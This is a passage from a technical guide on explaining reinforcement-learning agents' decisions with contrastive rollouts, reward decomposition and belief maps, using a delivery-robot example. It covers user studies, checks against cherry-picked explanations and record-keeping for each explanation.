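If the combining function is more complicated, a quantity may not have a fixed weight. Suppose C subtracted a tenth of the square of the number of steps, so that each further step lowered C by more than the last. Lin and colleagues would then use integrated gradients, a method that averages the slope of C as the totals change steadily from the foil's values to the fact's. Between 2.9 and 6 steps, the average slope is −0.89. Multiplying it by the difference of 3.1 steps gives a contribution of −2.76, which is exactly the change in C due to the extra steps.

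When there are many quantities, they shorten the explanation to a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of the fact's advantages that outweighs all its disadvantages. For the corridor, avoiding falls adds 4 points and the extra time subtracts 3.1, so "fewer falls" is sufficient. A watcher who read only that would not learn that the corridor is slower. Lin and colleagues avoid this problem by marking the sufficient set on a chart that shows all the contributions.

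Agents that based their decisions on the predictions did as well as standard agents in two control tasks, and as well or better in a strategy game. The explanations also exposed mistakes. In one game, an agent facing a large attack in the bottom lane added only one building there and lost. It had predicted that adding more would defend that lane, but it gave more weight to the damage it predicted it would do in the top lane. It had probably never lost to such an attack in training. The researchers left user studies for future work, so they didn't test whether other people would find the same mistakes.

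The belief maps in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (the maps of a taxi's expected future states) use the same idea with one quantity for every combination of state and action. Each number is how often the agent expects to be in that state and take that action, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates an action value, it updates the matching map in the same way. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results then gives exactly the action value:

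Q(state, action) = sum of (expected visits × reward)

Yau, Russell and Hadfield, who developed the method, prove that the action values aren't always enough to reconstruct these expectations after training. If two routes earn the same reward, the action value doesn't show which one the agent expects to take. So the agent has to build its map during training. The equation holds exactly for agents that store values in a table, if the action values and the map both start at zero, but only approximately for neural networks. The maps work best when there are few states. For larger problems, Yau and colleagues suggest mapping concepts instead of states, which again requires a vocabulary.

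Belief maps and self-predictions show what the agent learned to expect, rather than what the simulator produces in a rollout. The belief map of a poorly trained blackjack agent showed that it stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. On the resurfaced ramp, the robot would still predict 0.1 falls for carrying on from the first step, when accurate rollouts would average 0.01. Showing both figures would reveal that the robot's information is out of date.

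### Reward components and a missing word

Reward decomposition, which splits an action value into the parts contributed by each kind of reward, is the simplest case of this approach. The agent's network has a separate output for each kind, and the outputs add up to the action value. People usually see them as bars. For the delivery robot, the bars would be:

| Component | Corridor | Crossing | Corridor minus crossing |
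|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +20 | +18 | +2 |
| Time | −6 | −2.9 | −3.1 |
| Falls | 0 | −4 | +4 |
| Total | 14 | 11.1 | +2.9 |

The bars show the trade-off quickly, but they combine how likely an outcome is with how bad it is. A 10% chance of losing 40 points and a certain loss of 4 both produce a bar of −4. Someone deciding whether to put up a safety barrier needs to know which of these the bar represents.

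If the vocabulary has no word for a fall, the bars add up to 14 for the corridor and 15.1 for the crossing, so the crossing appears better by 1.1 points. The builder can detect this error because the crossing's bars no longer add up to 11.1.

If the builder instead includes the falls in a broader category called "travel costs", the bars add up correctly. That category is 6 for the corridor and 6.9 for the crossing, so viewers would conclude that the robot avoids the ramp because the ramp is slow. An explanation can therefore be sound in Lin and colleagues' sense and still give people the wrong reason.

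Events that carry no reward won't appear in any bar. For example, the robot might often block the corridor for people in wheelchairs but lose no points for it. The site manager would want to know about this, but it isn't a reason for the robot's choice, so the builder should report it separately as a side effect.

### Reducing the comparison to a sentence

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022) train one extra model, an "influence predictor", for each source of reward alongside the agent. They simulate the agent's route and the user's alternative, average each predictor's output along both, and describe the differences in words, such as "going up feels safer".

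In a test of this, 81 people had to predict which way an agent would go around obstacles in a small grid. After one practice round, 86% of those who read the sentences got both remaining predictions right, compared with 67% of those who saw the average action value of each route, 63% of those who saw a coloured map of values, and 55% of those who saw no explanation. Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was statistically significant.

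Naming the dangerous object probably helped. In one example, the two averages were 9.85 and 9.69, and nobody could tell from those numbers what to avoid. People who saw only such numbers often relied on what the agent had done earlier.

These sentences can still mislead. Each influence predictor in that experiment learned how strongly a reward could affect the agent if the agent headed straight for it. A robot waiting at the junction could still go up the ramp, so the predictor for falls would give it a high score even though its policy would never take it there. In a reward decomposition, by contrast, the falls component would be zero. The sentences also leave out amounts, so "the corridor feels safer" would be just as true if the corridor were compared with the resurfaced ramp.

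### What people understood and what they liked

Amitai and colleagues tested rollout videos against reward bars in two studies. They trained three simulated cars to value changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane by different amounts. Participants saw four decisions by each car and then judged which of two rewards it cared about more. In the first study, each person saw one type of explanation. In the second, everyone saw rollout videos, bars and the combination, each with a different car. The table gives the share of correct judgments:

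| What people saw | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the car's behaviour, with no explanation | 0.31 | – |
| Rollout videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Rollout videos and reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Rollout videos and bars did not differ significantly from each other.

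The benefit may not come entirely from combining video and bars. People who were shown only bars saw them for the action the car chose, while the combination also included bars for the foil. Two sets of bars without video might have done just as well, but neither study tested that. In the second study, participants also always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped, although the first study found nearly the same result without this problem.

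The question Amitai and colleagues quote has two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. By that standard, only the combination of the two explanations helped people do better than guessing, although Amitai and colleagues describe both single explanations as better than random.

In the second study, 57% of participants ranked rollout videos first and 53% ranked the combination last, with one calling it "too confusing". Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the first study, people who saw no explanation were the least accurate but had the highest average satisfaction, 5.4 out of 7, although the differences in satisfaction weren't significant.

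The 82 people surveyed by van der Waa and colleagues said they preferred explanations with plenty of information and ones about the agent's strategy, but that too was only a preference. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) warn that ratings like these measure only people's opinions, and call for tests of what people can do with an explanation.

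A builder can make a display that people like and that also informs them. Amitai and colleagues suggest revealing information in stages and letting people control how much they see at once. For the robot, the display could show the caption first, then bars for both actions after one click, and a video of a fall when someone clicks the "falls" bar. Nobody has yet tested whether showing the information in stages keeps the combination's accuracy.

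### Setting and testing a vocabulary

Lin and colleagues defend features chosen by hand on the grounds that the alternative is usually a picture that people have to interpret for themselves. They add that many applications already have suitable features. That is a reasonable defence, but the builder then needs a way to find out what the chosen words leave out. The following procedure combines methods from several of these papers with checks based on the robot example:

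1. List every kind of reward and every way a run can end. Lin and colleagues chose their features in much this way. For the robot, this gives steps, deliveries and falls.
2. Ask the people who will use the explanations to add to the list. Sreedharan and colleagues let people play two versions of a puzzle game and then name the concepts they thought mattered. Six people produced 25 concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for the other.
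3. Collect examples from both branches. Sreedharan and colleagues dropped any concept that produced fewer than ten examples in 1,000 simulated episodes. If a builder did this with the robot's normal trips, "fell" would be the first word to go, because the robot never uses the ramp. A thousand forced crossings would supply about 100 falls.
4. Test each classifier on runs it hasn't seen, and count false alarms and misses separately for each branch. A high overall accuracy can hide a classifier that misses most of the rare events.
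5. For each run, calculate the return from the summary alone and compare it with the actual return. Without a word for falls, a run with two steps and no delivery should return −2, but it actually returns −42. The builder should watch any run with a large gap and name whatever caused it.
6. Look inside each category for events that people would want to tell apart. This catches "travel costs", which passes the previous check.
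7. Check which items are decisive by removing each in turn. The corridor still leads by 0.9 points without deliveries and by 6 without time, so only the falls can reverse the ranking.
8. Show the summary to people who haven't seen the rollouts, and ask them what the robot would do if the ramp were safer or the corridor longer. If they expect it to avoid even a perfectly safe ramp, they have missed the reason for its choice.

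The builder should repeat the procedure whenever the robot or its surroundings change. If someone installs a lift, for example, the robot could get stuck in it, and a vocabulary written for corridors and ramps would have no word for that.

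## Checking the explanation before it is shown or trusted

An error in one choice can hide or magnify an error in another, so a builder who has made each choice carefully still needs to check the finished explanation. For example, having a word for "fell" doesn't help if the rollouts stop before the robot reaches the dangerous part of the ramp, or if the builder shows only a successful crossing.

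### Three explanations of the same decision

Suppose a builder has an accurate simulator and leaves out the customer's door. Here are three ways to explain the robot's turn into the corridor:

| | Short clip | Runner-up comparison | Full comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil | Ramp | Waiting, the second-best action | Ramp |
| After the first action | Robot keeps climbing | Agent's own policy | Robot keeps climbing |
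| Horizon | Three steps | Until delivery | Until both branches end |
| Chance | Likeliest path | No chance events | 1,000 rollouts of each branch |
| Vocabulary | Delivered or not | Deliveries and steps | Deliveries, falls and steps |
| Caption | "By the ramp, the parcel would have arrived. By the corridor, it had not." | "Waiting would have delayed the parcel by one step." | "The ramp saves three steps on 90% of trips and ends in a fall on 10%. On average, the corridor scores 2.9 points more." |

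Someone who sees the short clip will conclude that the robot made a mistake, and may ask an engineer to send it up the ramp. The robot would then fall on one trip in ten.

The runner-up comparison leaves the viewer thinking that the robot chose sensibly, which is true, but they learn nothing about the ramp.

The full comparison shows viewers that the robot gives up a little time to avoid an occasional fall. It also lets them dispute that trade-off. For example, a manager can object that the 40-point penalty for a fall is too harsh.

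The builder of the short clip may have meant well, since short videos are easier to follow, one path is simpler than a thousand, and delivering parcels is the robot's job. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) makes similar compromises for the board game Diplomacy. Its method simulates how the other players would respond to a move and shows their most common actions for only one turn, because people struggle to follow longer sequences. When the players are language models, their most common action is hard to count, so the method takes the most likely word at each point instead. The paper acknowledges that this can produce incorrect explanations.

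### How the choices interact

The builder could try to repair the short clip by changing its horizon, its treatment of chance or its vocabulary. The table gives every combination. "Points" means the builder counts deliveries, falls and steps and adds them up using the robot's rewards.

| Steps | Rollouts | Measure | Corridor | Ramp | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Likeliest path | Deliveries | 0 | 1 | Ramp |
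| 3 | Likeliest path | Points | −3 | 17 | Ramp |
| 3 | Many | Deliveries | 0% | 90% | Ramp |
| 3 | Many | Points | −3 | 11.1 | Ramp |
| All | Likeliest path | Deliveries | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| All | Likeliest path | Points | 14 | 17 | Ramp |
| All | Many | Deliveries | 100% | 90% | Corridor |
| All | Many | Points | 14 | 11.1 | Corridor |

No single repair puts the corridor ahead. That takes both the longer horizon and many rollouts.

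A richer vocabulary can make an explanation worse. Suppose the builder shows only the likeliest complete path for each route. The routes tie when only deliveries are counted, but the ramp comes out ahead when everything is counted, because the count then includes the corridor's extra steps and still leaves out the fall.

Counting deliveries over many complete runs gives the right ranking here, but it would also rank the corridor higher on the resurfaced ramp, where crossing scores more.

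### Comparing the fact with itself

The first check is to use the corridor as its own foil. The builder forces the robot into the corridor with the same code that forces it onto the ramp, then compares the result with the fact branch. Any consistent difference comes from the code. Perhaps the saved state left out the battery level, or one branch ran one step longer than the other.

Starting both branches from the same state can take some work. Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function to their bike-sharing simulator so that it could return to any intermediate state. They also had to make the simulator prepare the agent's observations the same way during training and explanation.

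If the branches share their random draws properly, the difference should be zero in every pair. If they don't, this check shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. When the example includes the customer's door again and the branches use separate draws, the two corridor branches differ by 4 points in half of all pairs. Averages over 10 pairs will often be more than 1 point from zero, so a builder with 10 pairs couldn't trust the corridor's 1-point lead over waiting. With 100 pairs, about 95% of averages fall within 0.55 points of zero.

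A simulator that ignores the robot's actions would pass this check. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes learned models with this fault, whose plausible futures hardly depend on the action. The builder should also compare the simulated outcomes of two actions that must lead to different results, such as driving into the corridor and standing still.

### Changing one setting at a time

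Next, the builder changes each setting of the full comparison in turn, and records both the ranking and the reason that a viewer would take from it:

| Change | Corridor minus foil | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | +2.9 | The ramp is quicker, but the robot may fall |
| Foil: waiting | +1 | Waiting wastes a step |
| Continuation rule: agent's policy after one step | +2 | The robot would turn back |
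| Horizon: three steps | −14.1 | The ramp delivers sooner |
| Chance: likeliest path | −3 | The ramp is shorter |
| Rollouts: 10 instead of 1,000 | −3 in 35% of attempts | The sample contains no falls |
| Simulator: 5% chance of a fall | −0.05 | The routes are about equally good |
| Vocabulary: no word for a fall | −1.1 | The ramp is quicker |

Changing the foil or the continuation rule leaves the corridor ahead of the ramp but changes the reason it is ahead. A builder who recorded only the ranking would miss that change. Each of the other changes can put the ramp ahead.

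This check works well here because it started from the full comparison, which was sound. If the builder started from the short clip and changed only its horizon, its treatment of chance or its vocabulary, the ramp would win or tie every time, so the wrong answer would look fairly robust. For a similar reason, *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) criticizes a common way of measuring which decisions matter in data analysis. The method assumes that the effects of the decisions add up, so it misses interactions between them.

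If simulation takes little compute, the builder can run every combination of settings. Five settings with three options each give 243 combinations. Otherwise, it makes sense to change settings two at a time, starting with the horizon and the treatment of chance.

Reasonable combinations of choices can produce very different results. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalysed one study in 3,072 defensible ways, and only six matched the original on all four outcomes. Matching on all four is a demanding standard, and a rollout usually has only one main conclusion. Even so, readers could not tell from the original result alone how much it depended on the choices behind it.

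### Comparing the branches with real runs

The checks so far can all be run inside one simulator, which may be wrong in the same way every time. *IMPLY* (2026) points out that many tests of world models have this weakness, because they check whether a model's predictions agree with each other. It proposes a stricter test. If a model predicts what happens when a robot pushes an object at several speeds, the weight and friction implied by each prediction should fit the same object. Simulated crossings at different speeds should likewise imply the same grip on the ramp. But a simulator that always made the ramp too grippy could still pass, so the builder needs to compare its predictions with real runs or runs in an exact simulator.

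*Rollback* (2026) made such a comparison by taking eight real, failed attempts at a robot task and replaying the recorded actions five times each in a learned world model. The image error was 1.74 times as large in the last quarter of a rollout as in the first. The system scored none of the 40 replays as a success, which matches the real outcomes.

That is reassuring, but five replays of the same attempt may all give the same result. If they do, the test amounts to eight trials, and eight trials without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 31%. The test also included no successful attempts, so it couldn't show whether the model reports failures that didn't happen.

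For the delivery robot, the builder should compare the number of falls in real crossings with the simulator's prediction. Suppose 20 real crossings produced two falls, which matches the simulator's 10% rate. If the true rate were 5.1%, at which the routes are equally good, 20 crossings would still produce two or more falls 27% of the time. The result gives some support for the simulator but not enough to settle which route is better.

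Wang and colleagues add that a simulator provides stronger evidence when it is more independent of the system under test. If the robot learned to drive inside the same world model that produces its explanations, an error in that model could affect both its driving and its explanations. If the model never simulated falls, the robot would learn to take the ramp, and the rollouts would make the ramp look safe.

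### Explanations selected to suit the builder

A builder can also pass all these checks and still choose which results to publish. Most research on this problem concerns other kinds of explanation, but its methods would be easy to apply to contrastive rollouts.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study explanations that describe how the facts of a case would have to differ for the decision to change. In their invented example, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and worked for two more years, but not that she would also have got it if she had been a man. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's own selection rule would have ranked another one higher.

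They then tested whether an auditor could catch a provider who did this. The provider claimed to choose the explanations that changed the fewest facts, but secretly avoided any that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the full code would have found nothing wrong after checking 10 cases, but after checking 100 would have found eight in which the provider had passed over a simpler explanation.

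General measures of quality didn't reveal the selection either. In 25 of 100 paired runs, the restricted explanations changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones. Hinns and colleagues also stress that an auditor who reproduces the result of a published procedure can't tell how many other runs the provider left out.

Rollouts are easy to cherry-pick in the same way. About 7% of random seeds produce at least three falls in ten crossings, so a builder who wants the ramp to look dangerous would find such a seed after trying about 14 on average. Rerunning the published seed would not expose the selection, because it would produce the same falls.

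Software can automate the search. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) looked for models that were at least as accurate as a standard one but whose explanations differed on which facts mattered. They aimed to push the most important fact out of the top three. A directed search succeeded within an hour on 15 of 23 data sets, and in less than six minutes on 14 of those.

Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone does this in practice. They also searched for a new model to explain, whereas the builder of a rollout would keep the same agent and search through foils, horizons and seeds. The builder's search would probably be quicker because it requires no training.

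One defence they propose is to plot the published result among the results of all plausible alternatives. Three falls in ten would stand out if the alternatives averaged one in ten. They also suggest committing to an analysis plan in advance.

### Letting a second person choose the foil

Someone other than the builder should choose the foil before anyone runs a rollout. Krarup and colleagues argue that users must be able to ask "why A rather than B?" When no user is available, a colleague can look at a map of the junction and a list of possible actions and write down the alternative they would have expected. Most people would probably write "the ramp", which would show the weakness of comparing against the runner-up.

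The colleague shouldn't know which foil makes the robot look good. If the colleague and the builder choose different foils, the builder can show both. When choosing foils, they can also agree on the horizon, the number of rollouts and the seeds. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing seeds in advance and publishing the settings and the computing budget.

### Asking viewers to predict a new decision

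The last check is whether people can use the explanation, which their ratings of it won't show. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, people rated two kinds of explanation almost equally for understanding, but identified the agent's goal nearly twice as often with one as with the other.

A better test is a new decision where different reasons lead to different predictions. Suppose another junction has the same ramp but a 12-step corridor. The corridor is now worth 8 points and the crossing 11.1. Someone who understood the full comparison should expect the robot to cross, while someone who concluded that it always avoids ramps should expect it to take the corridor.

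The builder then runs the robot to find the right answer. If viewers predict a crossing and the robot takes the corridor, they may have understood the explanation, but it didn't give the robot's real reason, as with the robot programmed never to use slopes. It is best to test several junctions because an explanation of one action may fit only the circumstances of that episode, as Rachum and colleagues warn.

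The question must not give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers note that an agent's next action is easy to check but may be easy to guess. In the goal experiment, one kind of explanation listed the rewards the agent expected, and only one of the four goals involved negative rewards. People identified that goal about half the time and did little better than chance on the others.

It also helps to ask viewers for a prediction both before and after the explanation. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, with 29 people and a simulated search-and-rescue team. A language model wrote the explanations from a simplified copy of the agent's policy, and they raised the odds of a correct prediction about fourfold. But participants couldn't reliably detect false statements in the explanations, so a builder can't rely on viewers to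 catch errors.

Asking twice also shows how many people an explanation misled. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) examined language models' explanations of their own behaviour, and used other models to make the predictions. About 7% of the explanations from frontier models and about 15% of those from small ones led every predictor to the wrong answer.

A builder can automate part of this test. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) explained three agents that had learned different priorities in Crafter, a survival game. For each explanation, a language model wrote five predictions of what the agent would do if some detail of the game changed. The researchers made each change, ran the agent and counted the correct predictions.

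Explanations that language models wrote without checking their claims scored between 0.14 and 0.18 out of 1, despite scoring 0.98 or more for fluency. The researchers' method splits a draft into claims and tests them on the agent before anyone reads it. For example, if the draft attributes an action to the agent's interest in iron, the method can remove the iron and see whether the action changes. Testing the claims raised the score to 0.46. Asking the language model to reflect on and rewrite its draft without testing the claims gave only 0.18.

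Even with testing, more than half of the predictions were wrong. The predictions came from the explanations, so explanations with simpler claims may have had easier tests. Kim, Mun and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the agents better.

Passing a behavioural test doesn't prove that an explanation describes how the agent decided. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes this point about robots that write out their reasoning. If the reasoning produces the action, the two will be consistent, but they can also be consistent when it doesn't. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that different tests can rank the same explanations differently, so the builder should state which test the explanation passed.

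### When the conclusion is not stable

If the conclusion changes during these checks, the right response depends on which setting changed it. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which concerns data analysis in social science, separates choices that are truly arbitrary from those that change the question or make the answer worse, and from those where nobody is sure. For the robot, this suggests:

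- If the result depends on the seed, run more rollouts until it settles, and report the range.
- If two foils or continuation rules give different results, give each its own caption. "The robot would have turned back" and "crossing would have risked a fall" answer different questions, and averaging them would answer neither.
- If one setting is plainly worse, such as a horizon that cuts off one delivery, drop it and note why.
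- If the result depends on an unknown fact, such as the ramp's fall rate, state the value at which it changes.

It isn't always obvious which case applies. *Making Uncertainty Visible*, for example, reports difficulty in deciding whether its own choice of machine-learning algorithm was arbitrary.

If the ranking remains uncertain, the caption should not name a winner. With two falls in 20 crossings, it could read, "The ramp is faster but riskier. We don't yet have enough test crossings to know which route is better overall." Anyone who needs the answer for a safety decision should wait for more crossings.

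Viewers will usually need only one caption and the value at which the conclusion changes, with the other combinations the builder tried available in a record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier research in which large numbers of alternatives, or poorly justified ones, could overwhelm people and hide real effects.

### A record for every explanation

The record can be short. If the robot's fall rate came from those 20 crossings, it might look like this:

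| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Corridor |
| Foil | Crossing the ramp |
| Who chose the foil | The site manager, before any rollouts |
| Continuation rule | Two forced steps up the ramp, then the robot's own policy |
| Horizon | Until the robot in each branch has delivered the parcel or fallen |
| Simulator | Site simulator with a 10% fall rate, based on 2 falls in 20 real crossings |
| Treatment of chance | New random draws, shared between branches where the same event occurs in both |
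| Number of rollouts | 1,000 pairs, with seeds fixed in advance |
| Outcome vocabulary | Deliveries, falls and steps |
| What would change the conclusion | A fall rate below about 5.1%, which the test crossings don't rule out |
| Other versions tried | Waiting as the foil: corridor ahead by 1 point |
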